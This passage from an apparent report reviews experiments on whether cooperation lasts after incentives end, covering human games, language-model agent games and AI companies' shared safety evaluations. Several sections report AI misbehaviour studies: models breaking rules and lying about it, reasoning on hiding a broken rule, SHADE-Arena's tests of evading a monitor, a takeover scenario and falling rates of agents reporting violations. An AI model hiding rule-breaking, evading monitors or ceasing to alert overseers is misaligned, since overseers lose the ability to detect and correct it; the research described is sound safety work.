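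The givers might still have assumed that the recipient was as kind or as selfish as their earlier partners, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 people and recipients who had not taken part in the first stage. Giving was again higher after the cooperative environment, at 27.4% compared with 16.5%.

They attribute the effect to habit, meaning that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a rule of thumb. In line with this explanation, the environment had a clear effect on the 65 participants who got at least one question wrong in a short test with tempting but incorrect answers, while the effect was not statistically significant among the 31 who answered everything correctly. This makes the effect less likely to carry over to the running example, because a company that decides about evaluations at board meetings probably relies less on habit than a student does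 in a quick game.

In a second experiment, with 122 participants, people from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. This suggests that experiencing cooperation can produce new punishers, which matters for the models in which punishers gradually disappear. The experiment does not show that years under an outside inspectorate would have the same effect, because the players in the first stage had sustained cooperation through their own responses to each other.

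Every participant went through either the cooperative or the uncooperative environment, so the difference in giving might mean that the cooperative games made people more generous, that the uncooperative ones made them less generous, or both. A third group that skipped the first stage would have made it possible to distinguish these explanations.

### Spillovers from a rule that has ended

*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) did include a group without any incentive. In the experiment, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, in fixed groups of four. Players received 20 points for each game, and each point contributed returned half a point to every member.

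The control groups had no rule in either game. In a second set of groups, one of the two games required everyone to contribute all 20 points, and a player who gave less lost all earnings from that game in that round. In a third set, each member voted on the required minimum, and the lowest vote applied. Before and after the 20 rounds, everyone also made a single decision in a game without a rule.

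While the imposed rule was in force, 99.6% of decisions complied with it. Contributions also rose in the unregulated game played alongside it, by an average of 3.4 points compared with the control groups, or about 30% of the increase in the regulated game. The rise in the unregulated game came mainly from people who would have contributed anyway. The share of players who contributed hardly changed (78%, compared with 76% in the control groups), but contributors gave 15.6 points instead of 11.5.

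After the rule ended, players made one decision with their old partners and another with people they had never met. Engl and colleagues later ran two further versions with 192 new participants. In one, a majority of three could choose either no minimum or a minimum of the full 20 points. In the other, the experimenters imposed a minimum that started low and rose over time, following the average minimum that voting groups had chosen in the main experiment.

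| Rule that ended | Contributions to old partners | Contributions to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Full contribution, imposed | Higher than in control groups | No significant difference |
| Minimum chosen by unanimity | Higher than in control groups | Higher than in control groups |
| None or full, chosen by majority | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Rising minimum, imposed | Higher than in control groups | No significant difference |

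Engl and colleagues conclude that the effect extends to strangers, but contributions support this for only one of the four rules. After either of the two main rules, however, participants expected more from strangers than the control groups did, and were more willing to match what strangers contributed. This is the reverse of the pessimism that Mulder and colleagues found.

How to classify the result depends on the comparison. Part of the gain persisted relative to the control groups. Compared with their own first decision, before any rule existed, the groups that had experienced one of the two main rules showed no significant change, while the control groups contributed significantly less. The rules thus appear to have preserved people's initial willingness to cooperate by sparing them 20 disappointing rounds without rules. That is a real benefit for a scheme that would otherwise have decayed,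 but an evaluator with no control group would have missed it and recorded only a return to the old level.

Cooperation fell back completely among Fehr and Gächter's partners but not in the experiment by Engl and colleagues, perhaps because Engl and colleagues measured only one decision after the rule ended, while Fehr and Gächter followed their groups for ten rounds. The higher starting point that Engl and colleagues found might also have disappeared if the players had continued.

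Another possible cause is that the players in the newer experiment always had an unregulated game alongside the regulated one. They could see what their partners contributed voluntarily, so they already had evidence of each other's motives when the rule ended. A foundation could do the same by subsidising some kinds of evaluation and leaving others voluntary from the start. If developers share the voluntary findings too, each has evidence that the others will continue after the subsidy ends.

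The spillover to the unregulated game also grew over time when the required minimum rose gradually, whether the players had chosen the minimum or the experimenters had imposed it, but showed no clear trend when the full requirement applied from the first round. In the punisher model, by contrast, a strong early subsidy leaves more punishers behind than a weak one. A funder might face a trade-off between establishing cooperation quickly and letting people get used to it, though no experiment has yet tested both effects together.

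Voting on the rule was not enough to make its effects last. Groups that could choose the rule by majority adopted the full requirement in 93% of rounds, but the spillover was only 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Engl and colleagues could not explain why the same requirement worked better when they imposed it.

### When punishing is profitable

The experiments so far concern people who contribute because of an incentive. A funder could also pay the people who enforce contributions. In the models, this payment can only help punishers survive, but it may have a different effect on the people they punish.

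*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports nine experiments with economic games and judgement tasks, four of them preregistered. When third parties could profit from punishing, cooperation fell immediately. It remained lower even when the punishments were of the kind that best supports cooperation. People expected a punisher with a financial interest to also penalise those who had behaved well, and they came to see self-interest as the norm.

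This is crowding out through what people infer from the punishment. A fine shows disapproval when the punisher loses money by imposing it, but when the punisher profits, it may show only that fines are lucrative.

In the running example, a fine costs the punisher 0.2. With a payment of 0.1 per fine, the punisher would still lose money, while a payment of 0.3 would leave a profit of 0.1. The findings are a reason for a funder to pay punishers less than each fine costs them, or to pay a salary that doesn't depend on the number of fines. They are also a reason not to pay auditors only for the violations they catch, which already failed in the auditing model for a different reason.

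Participants who stood to gain from more cooperation chose conditions that paid punishers, and did not foresee that they would earn less as a result. Members of an industry scheme could make the same mistake when they design its enforcement.

Alam and Rai studied what happens when punishment becomes profitable, so their study is not evidence about what happens when the profit is withdrawn. If the payments did change how people see the norm, ending them might not restore the earlier view, just as ending the day-care fine did not restore punctuality. Ending them could also restore it, because people who kept punishing without pay would show that their disapproval was sincere.

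### How people respond to a rival's last move

After a subsidy ends, the effect of the first defection depends on how the others react. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied such reactions with 338 participants playing in pairs. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which advanced one step, and unsafe development, which advanced 1.5 steps and earned more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

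The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Both hypotheses were preregistered.

The more interesting findings come from an analysis designed after these null results, so they need confirmation. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to unsafe development by roughly 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the estimate for race position was less certain and depended on recent moves. Players who started with an unsafe choice were more likely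 to make unsafe choices later.

No incentive ended during this experiment, and each pair faced the same risk level throughout, so it supports none of the three outcomes. It does suggest that defection could spread after a subsidy is withdrawn. If one developer stops sharing because it no longer receives the subsidy, others may stop in response, including some that would have continued at their own expense. The prospect of such retaliation can also deter a developer from stopping, as it did in the race models with conditional players.

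Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the choices. It reproduced the broad pattern across risk levels, but it fit best when payoffs only weakly influenced copying and players tried strategies at random fairly often. The models with strong selection may therefore overstate how orderly people's response to withdrawal would be.

### What short games leave open

The studies in which an incentive ended do not agree on a single outcome.

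| Incentive that ended | Comparison | Outcome for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Groups without punishment so far | Return to the old level |
| Sanction in a social dilemma | People who never had the sanction | Return on average, harm where trust was high |
| Bonus or fine from the experimenter | Groups with neither | Fall, which the experimenters interpret as harm |
| Required minimum contribution | Groups with no minimum | Partial persistence with old partners for most rules |
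| Day-care fine | Centres without a fine | Below the old level |
| Payments for trees in pastures | Farmers outside the programme | Persistence |

The two field cases lasted longer than the laboratory games and had the clearest effects, in opposite directions. Farmers kept a practice that had probably become worthwhile in itself, while parents had lost a reason to be punctual and no payoff took its place. Neither case involved competitors who could punish each other, so these payoffs and motives are only part of what would matter among developers.

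The laboratory games were better controlled but ended too soon to test slower processes, such as the gradual loss of punishers. After losing the incentive, participants played ten rounds in one experiment and five in another. In a third, they made a single decision with each group. No newcomers joined the groups either. Cooperation that persists through a short game could therefore still collapse later.

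Games with strangers are designed to isolate habit and moral motivation, but they remove the prospect of meeting again, which could keep far-sighted developers cooperating. Even the participants who stayed in the same group in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew which round would be the last, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

Peysakhovich and Rand's first stage comes closer to an open-ended relationship. In the second experiment, players cooperated in 58% of decisions when the chance of another round was 7/8 and exploitation paid less, and in 22% when the game usually ended after one round. These players cooperated without outside payment, but they had never received any. A test of shared evaluation would need to fine or subsidise players in a long relationship, withdraw the incentive without announcing an end to the game, and then follow the players for long enough to see whether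 the first defection spreads.

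## Experiments with language-model agents

Companies increasingly let agents built on language models act for them, and a developer might let one decide which evaluation findings to share. Researchers have had these agents play the same kinds of games as human participants. How an agent responds when a subsidy or fine ends depends on its training, its instructions and its record of earlier rounds.

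People remember a fine after it ends, but a language model's weights do not change while it plays, so an earlier fine can affect its choices only through text it can still read. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents see the last five rounds, including the reasons they gave for their own decisions. If the experimenters abolished fines in this game, almost no direct trace of them would remain after five rounds, although agents might continue a pattern that began under the fines. To behave like the parents in the day-care study, such an agent would probably need a longer memory or further training on what happened under the fine.

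None of the six studies below takes an incentive away from agents that have played under it. Some compare separate groups with and without an incentive, one lets agents choose between the two, and others change the payoffs from one run to the next. They are evidence of how agents behave without an incentive, but the same agents may behave differently after losing one.

### Separate groups with and without punishment

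In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. All agents in an organisation received the same reward, based on the organisation's overall result. At several points during training, the researchers had copies of the model play games outside its training, including a public goods game.

Without punishment, average contributions were about half of the endowment after 50 training steps. They rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 50–53% just before training ended at step 200. With a punishment stage, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

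If agents that lost the punishment stage behaved like agents that never had one, withdrawing it at step 100 would lower contributions by about 15 percentage points, and withdrawing it at step 150 would lower them by about 65 points. Observing only the groups with punishment would not reveal this difference, because they contributed nearly everything at both steps.

Contributions also fell gradually within each game. The agents started with generous contributions at every stage of training, but from step 150 onward, no agent contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100.

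*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) is a working draft on the Qwen 2.5 family of models. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same returns as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The option to punish had no effect, and agents aimed their punishments at contributors. Abolishing punishment would probably change little for these agents, because it was not what made them contribute.

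Without punishment, human contributions in the data that Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of an endowment of 20. The models' contributions rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. When Teo told the largest model that it was playing the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested. Models with instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests, contributed more at the start than models without it. This suggests that at least part of their cooperation comes from that training.

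Agents that contribute steadily may still respond to a defector. Teo also asked them how much they would contribute at different average contributions by the others. For each token the average fell, the largest model cut its own contribution by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens, much as human conditional cooperators do. A model about one-twentieth of its size cut its contribution by only 0.1 to 0.2 tokens. If one developer's agent stopped sharing after a subsidy ended, larger models might therefore stop too, while smaller ones kept sharing.

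### Agents that choose whether to have enforcement

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents built on the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without these options. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from the recipient.

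With all seven agents in one group, an agent gained about 15.4 tokens by withholding its 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishment, that agent would lose 18, so they could make withholding unprofitable at little expense.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to join the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
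| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models cooperate less, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they ran o1-preview only once.

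The table cannot establish how much the sanctions increased cooperation, because agents that intend to contribute may also prefer a group with sanctions. The results for GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini suggest that sanctions were neither necessary nor sufficient for high contributions. GPT-4o-mini contributed at least 15 tokens in 83% of its decisions but joined the group with sanctions in only 59%. It must therefore have contributed that much in more than half of its decisions in the other group, where nobody could punish it. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half of its tokens.

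The o1-mini agents came closest to a withdrawal of sanctions. They gradually left the group with sanctions, and their contributions fell to zero. But an agent that has decided to contribute nothing has a reason to leave a group that can punish it, so the fall in contributions may have caused the departures rather than resulted from them.

All the models used rewards more often than punishments, unlike the people in the experiment on which the game was based. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Since a reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, mutual rewards leave the group no richer. A group that relies on them also gets little practice in deterring defectors, which it would need to do after an outside fine ended.

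Agents that write their own rules may leave out enforcement too. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) had six agents propose rules and vote on them every ten turns in three environments, including a public goods game. The rules typically set a minimum contribution or called for fairness. One quoted rule imposed a 5% penalty on low contributors, but in 30 runs no group proposed that members pay to punish each other. A foundation that expected its members' agents to design their own enforcement before it left might end up with rules that nobody had a duty to enforce.

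### Contributions that hardly respond to payoffs

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that faced a shared risk of loss instead of fines. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

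A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays 20 units and keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability $1-p$. The group therefore does better by reaching the target only if

$$20 > 40(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. Four of them contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing could only reduce their own payoff.

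Agents still contributed at zero risk, the condition in the experiment closest to having no incentive. But each game was a new run, so no agent experienced the removal of the risk. The standard prompt may also have encouraged contributions, since it told agents that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split, but the pattern was the same with more neutral wording.

When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but they contributed about the same amount whichever strategy that was. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore does not explain the behaviour either. When five scripted partners never contributed, the group could not reach the target, but every model still contributed something.

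A prompt stating that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered did lead most models to contribute less at zero risk. Even with this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its equal share at high risk. A developer reviewing its costs after a subsidy ended could easily give its agent the same instruction, so cooperation that initially survives the loss of the subsidy may still end later.

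Agents that contribute regardless of payoffs can also keep contributing after it stops being useful. Niranjani and colleagues let agents write their own rules, and also used an automated search to find rules that worked well in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The rules found by the search required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens each round and to pay a token to punish those who did not. The researchers then applied the same rules in new runs with lower multipliers.

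At a multiplier of 0.75, six agents who each contribute ten tokens get back 7.5 each, so every contribution reduces the group's total. The researchers scored each group on a combination of productivity, survival and harm.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

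The rules from the search went from best to worst because agents kept contributing and punishing when they should have stopped. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the current multiplier and adapted to it. This experiment changed the value of the public good but left punishment in place, so it shows enforcement continuing after it had stopped being useful. It does not test whether cooperation lasts after enforcement is withdrawn. The same problem could arise in shared evaluation if developers' agents kept running and demanding tests that new models had made uninformative.

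### Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

In other games, current models respond strongly to the rules of the interaction. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, which compares several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Six language models played five games against each other and made more than 50,000 decisions.

A contract makes payments between players depend on what they do. For example, the five developers could agree that anyone who withholds findings pays the others 0.5, which makes sharing the better choice because withholding gains a developer only 0.4. A mediator decides for the players who delegate to it, and can cooperate only if the others have delegated too. Repetition means that the same players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier choices, while with reputation they meet new partners who can see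 their record.

Tewolde and his co-authors prove that all four can in theory sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In practice, the results differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
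| Reputation, with former partners' records | 0.227 | not reported |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | not reported |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The first column averages over four social dilemmas. For the second, the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the mix of models. Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they spell out the changed incentives, while agents have to interpret a reputation before they can act on it. More information made reputation less effective. He cautions that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of the mechanisms.

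Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated, and selection eliminated it. The other models cooperated under contracts only because the contracts gave them a reason to. If a platform stopped enforcing contracts among these models, cooperation would probably collapse almost at once, even if the cooperation rate had been close to 1 for years.

Repetition does not depend on a funder in this way. After selection, it supported nearly as much cooperation as contracts did, which is encouraging for a scheme whose members will keep working together.

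Agents almost always defected in CoopEval, which seems to conflict with Huynh and colleagues' finding that agents contributed at zero risk. The studies used different games, prompts and models, any of which could explain the difference. Teo proposes that a model retrieves a typical response to a category of game instead of working out what the particular game rewards. If so, an agent might share findings when its instructions describe a joint safety effort but withhold them when the instructions describe competition between firms, even if the payoffs are identical.

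### How selection and further training can undo cooperation

If agents cooperate because of their training, they will keep cooperating when a subsidy ends, even though their earnings change. In the models with imitating players, cooperation starts to decline as soon as defectors earn more than cooperators. With language-model agents, cooperation may not decline until a company changes its agent's instructions, switches to another model or installs an update.

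Switching is a form of selection, because companies are likely to copy whichever agents earn the most. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which model would spread. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30, with groups formed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly the equal share if the risk was moderate or high.

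This happens because a player who contributes less than others in the same group always earns more than they do. If the risk is 90% and a group misses its target, a player who contributed 10 units keeps 3 on average, and one who contributed 20 keeps 2. In a successful group, however, a player who contributed 20 keeps 20. Companies that compare their agents only with their immediate partners' agents would therefore copy the free rider, while companies that also looked at successful groups elsewhere would copy the contributor. Because so few companies develop advanced AI, comparison within a single group is probably closer to their situation.

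If a group has no margin, one player who stops contributing can make it miss its target. Six players who each contribute 20 units reach the target of 120 exactly. If one of them stops in the last round, the pool holds 118 and everyone faces the catastrophe. When Huynh and colleagues mixed models, they often saw groups fail this way if each player gave exactly an equal share, while groups that had contributed more than needed could absorb the shortfall.

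Training can change behaviour faster than selection does. In the Avalon-M1 experiment, contributions without punishment fell from 81% to 31% within 50 training steps, although nobody was training the model to play public goods games. If several developers used agents built on the same model, one update could change all of them. In the game with rising returns, cooperation spreads when the share of cooperators is above 40% and dies out when it is below, so a single update that cut the share from 81% to 31% would be enough to make cooperation die out.

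Later versions of the model also did worse in a Stag Hunt with eight agents. Six of them had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while anyone who chose the hare received a guaranteed four tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, which on average is fewer than the six needed. In their reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff and doubted whether enough others would join, but they did not express more self-interest. A scheme that no longer needs subsidies because its members benefit from mutual cooperation could likewise fail if their agents became more cautious.

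Training may also weaken enforcement even while agents' own conduct stays good. Zarov and colleagues placed agents in a scenario where they could take control from a human committee. No agent took control at any stage of training. At step 50, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onward they reported one in at most 7% of runs. In a second scenario, agents under pressure from others to join a cyberattack kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the people in charge fell from 77% to almost zero. In a third scenario, involving a falsified safety report, reporting to the regulator fell and later recovered.

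The researchers suggest that agents stopped reporting violations because training never rewarded it, though their experiments do not establish the cause. The pattern resembles the unnoticed loss of punishers in the evolutionary models. A funder that relies on agents' trained cooperation would need to retest it without punishment after every major update, and check separately whether agents still report violations.

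## What AI companies have done about shared safety evaluation

No outside body appears to have subsidised or fined AI companies over shared safety evaluation and then stopped, so the companies' actions do not test the evolutionary game models. They do show what the companies have shared voluntarily, what got in the way, and which incentives someone could later withdraw.

### Two companies test each other's models

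In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August both published their findings. Each tested models the other had already released, using the API, the interface that lets outside programmers use a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), help with harmful requests, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. In the most laborious part, an agent built on Anthropic's own model, Claude, held long simulated conversations with each model, and another Claude model scored the results.

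GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs and bombs, and a direct request was usually enough. Anthropic also published results showing that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of the safety tests, and that o3 was the only model from either company that did not struggle with sycophancy.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models protected hidden instructions well but resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which kept false answers rare but made the models less useful. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would break rules and lie about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least often, and OpenAI found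 almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

Neither company treats the results as a ranking. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the conversations. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so they may miss those specific to Claude. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could quote passages of Opus 4's reasoning about how to hide a broken rule.

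In the public goods game, both companies count as cooperators because they ran tests and published what they found. Neither account mentions a subsidy or a threatened fine. Bowman and colleagues learned about limitations in Anthropic's models and improved their own tools. OpenAI gained test scenarios in areas it had not concentrated on and outside confirmation of some of its research priorities. These private benefits and the companies' other motives were enough for at least one round of cooperation.

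Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises like this one to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing test materials could reach more developers. Anthropic was already doing this, for example with SHADE-Arena, which measures whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Publishing takes fewer resources per user than a joint exercise, but companies that publish nothing can also use the materials.

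### Access lost between the tests and the reports

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the two companies published their findings, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, in the run-up to GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard practice.

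Both descriptions could be accurate. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* relays a report that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and writing, and also on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. A company can use the same access to find flaws in a rival's model and to catch up with it, so if the rival ends that access for commercial reasons, safety testing may suffer too.

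Accounts differ on how much the dispute affected safety testing. Crouse writes that Anthropic would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic promised to keep such access open in general but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. The dispute therefore does not show that shared evaluation ended. It was also not a punishment for free riding, since OpenAI had just taken part in the joint exercise.

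OpenAI did not restrict Anthropic's access in return, so the conditional retaliation in the race models did not occur. In June, Anthropic had also cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding start-up. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that computing capacity was limited and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Access that depends on commercial relations can evidently disappear without any change in how either side behaves on safety.

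### A binding agreement that may not exist

By September 2026 there were reports of a more durable arrangement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would stress-test the other's commercial models through its API and neither would keep data from the tests. This restriction on data would address part of the 2025 dispute by making it harder to use safety access for product development.

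Rai wrote on 22 September that the companies were still negotiating. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claimed that they had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the idea in the "recent past", before that year's run of security incidents. That timing fits stalled talks better than active ones, but neither company appears to have confirmed signing or abandoning the agreement. The 2025 exercise had not become routine a year later, since the companies still needed to negotiate a new deal.

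The reported terms covered only models already on sale, so a tester could find a flaw only after customers had been exposed to it. In the same month, Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, proposed that competing companies test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Testing before release would protect users better, but a company would have to show its unreleased products to its closest competitors, which would raise the net cost of cooperating.

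### The planned standards body

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its aims include better evaluations and a public library of solutions, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST announced agreements that gave a government institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), some in the industry doubt that the institute's successor has the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems.

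In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with US government backing. He compared it to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. A plan for a body on the same model emerged in September. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they had first wanted federal oversight.

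The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). ETV Bharat reports that SAFA would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The founders were still considering whether it should also assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

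Headlines from that month differ on how far the companies had got. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports an agreement, while *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes work still under way. OpenAI's statements support only the second description. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together for several weeks, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that a standards body was in preparation. The founders do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

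On 4 December, executives from all three companies attended the launch of a different initiative, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace. The principles state that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the industry backs the principles and that they are not meant to shape future regulation.

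FINRA is effective because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The comparison with FINRA leaves out these conditions. If a purely private body expelled an AI developer, the developer could still sell its models. Meta has already rejected industry-wide coordination. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. If he is right, they will test their own models without outside incentives, but those reasons would not lead them to share the findings with rivals.

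Competition law may also make it harder for the members to punish anyone. A joint refusal to work with a secretive developer could look like a boycott by its competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies also lobbying for new rules. Lehane saw no need for an exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. The Straits Times reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, has raised the charge of a cartel. Companies that expect a lawsuit for penalising a free rider will probably leave that to others.

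### Who pays, and who could punish a company that shirks

The best-known voluntary pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so companies that ignore it risk only their reputation and the government's goodwill. The accord can lapse without anyone cancelling it, for example if a later administration loses interest.

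The accord may already have had some effect. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to its commitments under the accord. The evaluators get much deeper access than Anthropic had in 2025, including access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

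OpenAI bears at least the cost of opening its systems and providing staff to explain them. Its rivals benefit if the evaluators publish methods and findings that apply to other models, and Goodfire plans to publish what it discovers. If the accord lapsed, the evaluators would keep their expertise and the published work would stay available, but OpenAI could let the agreements run out.

Laws are harder to abandon. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI have backed rival bills. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the bill Anthropic supported would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results. The state's attorney general could sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a less strict bill.

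Under such a law, the audited company would probably pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so it could still shop around for a lax one. The attorney general would punish violations at public expense, so no company would have to punish another. The incentive would last until the legislature repealed the law or federal law overrode it. After that, companies would still have their test environments, and trained auditors would be looking for work. Companies might continue testing for their own benefit, but they could stop publishing the results.

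A pooled assessment fund would separate auditors' income from the companies they test. Developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The AI Safety Fund, which the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2023 with more than $10 million, is a small, similar fund for research. SAFA could become a larger version, because Hassabis expects the industry to pay most of its costs, according to The Straits Times.

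Like the punishment funds in the models, the shared fund would have to penalise companies that stop paying. With only three founders, it could lose a third of its budget if one withdrew.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who could punish shirking | What would remain if it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, at least for its own controls and for giving access | Nobody by law; customers, investors and politicians could react | Evaluators' expertise and published findings |
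| Planned standards body | Mostly the industry | The members, if they give it that power | Any published benchmarks |
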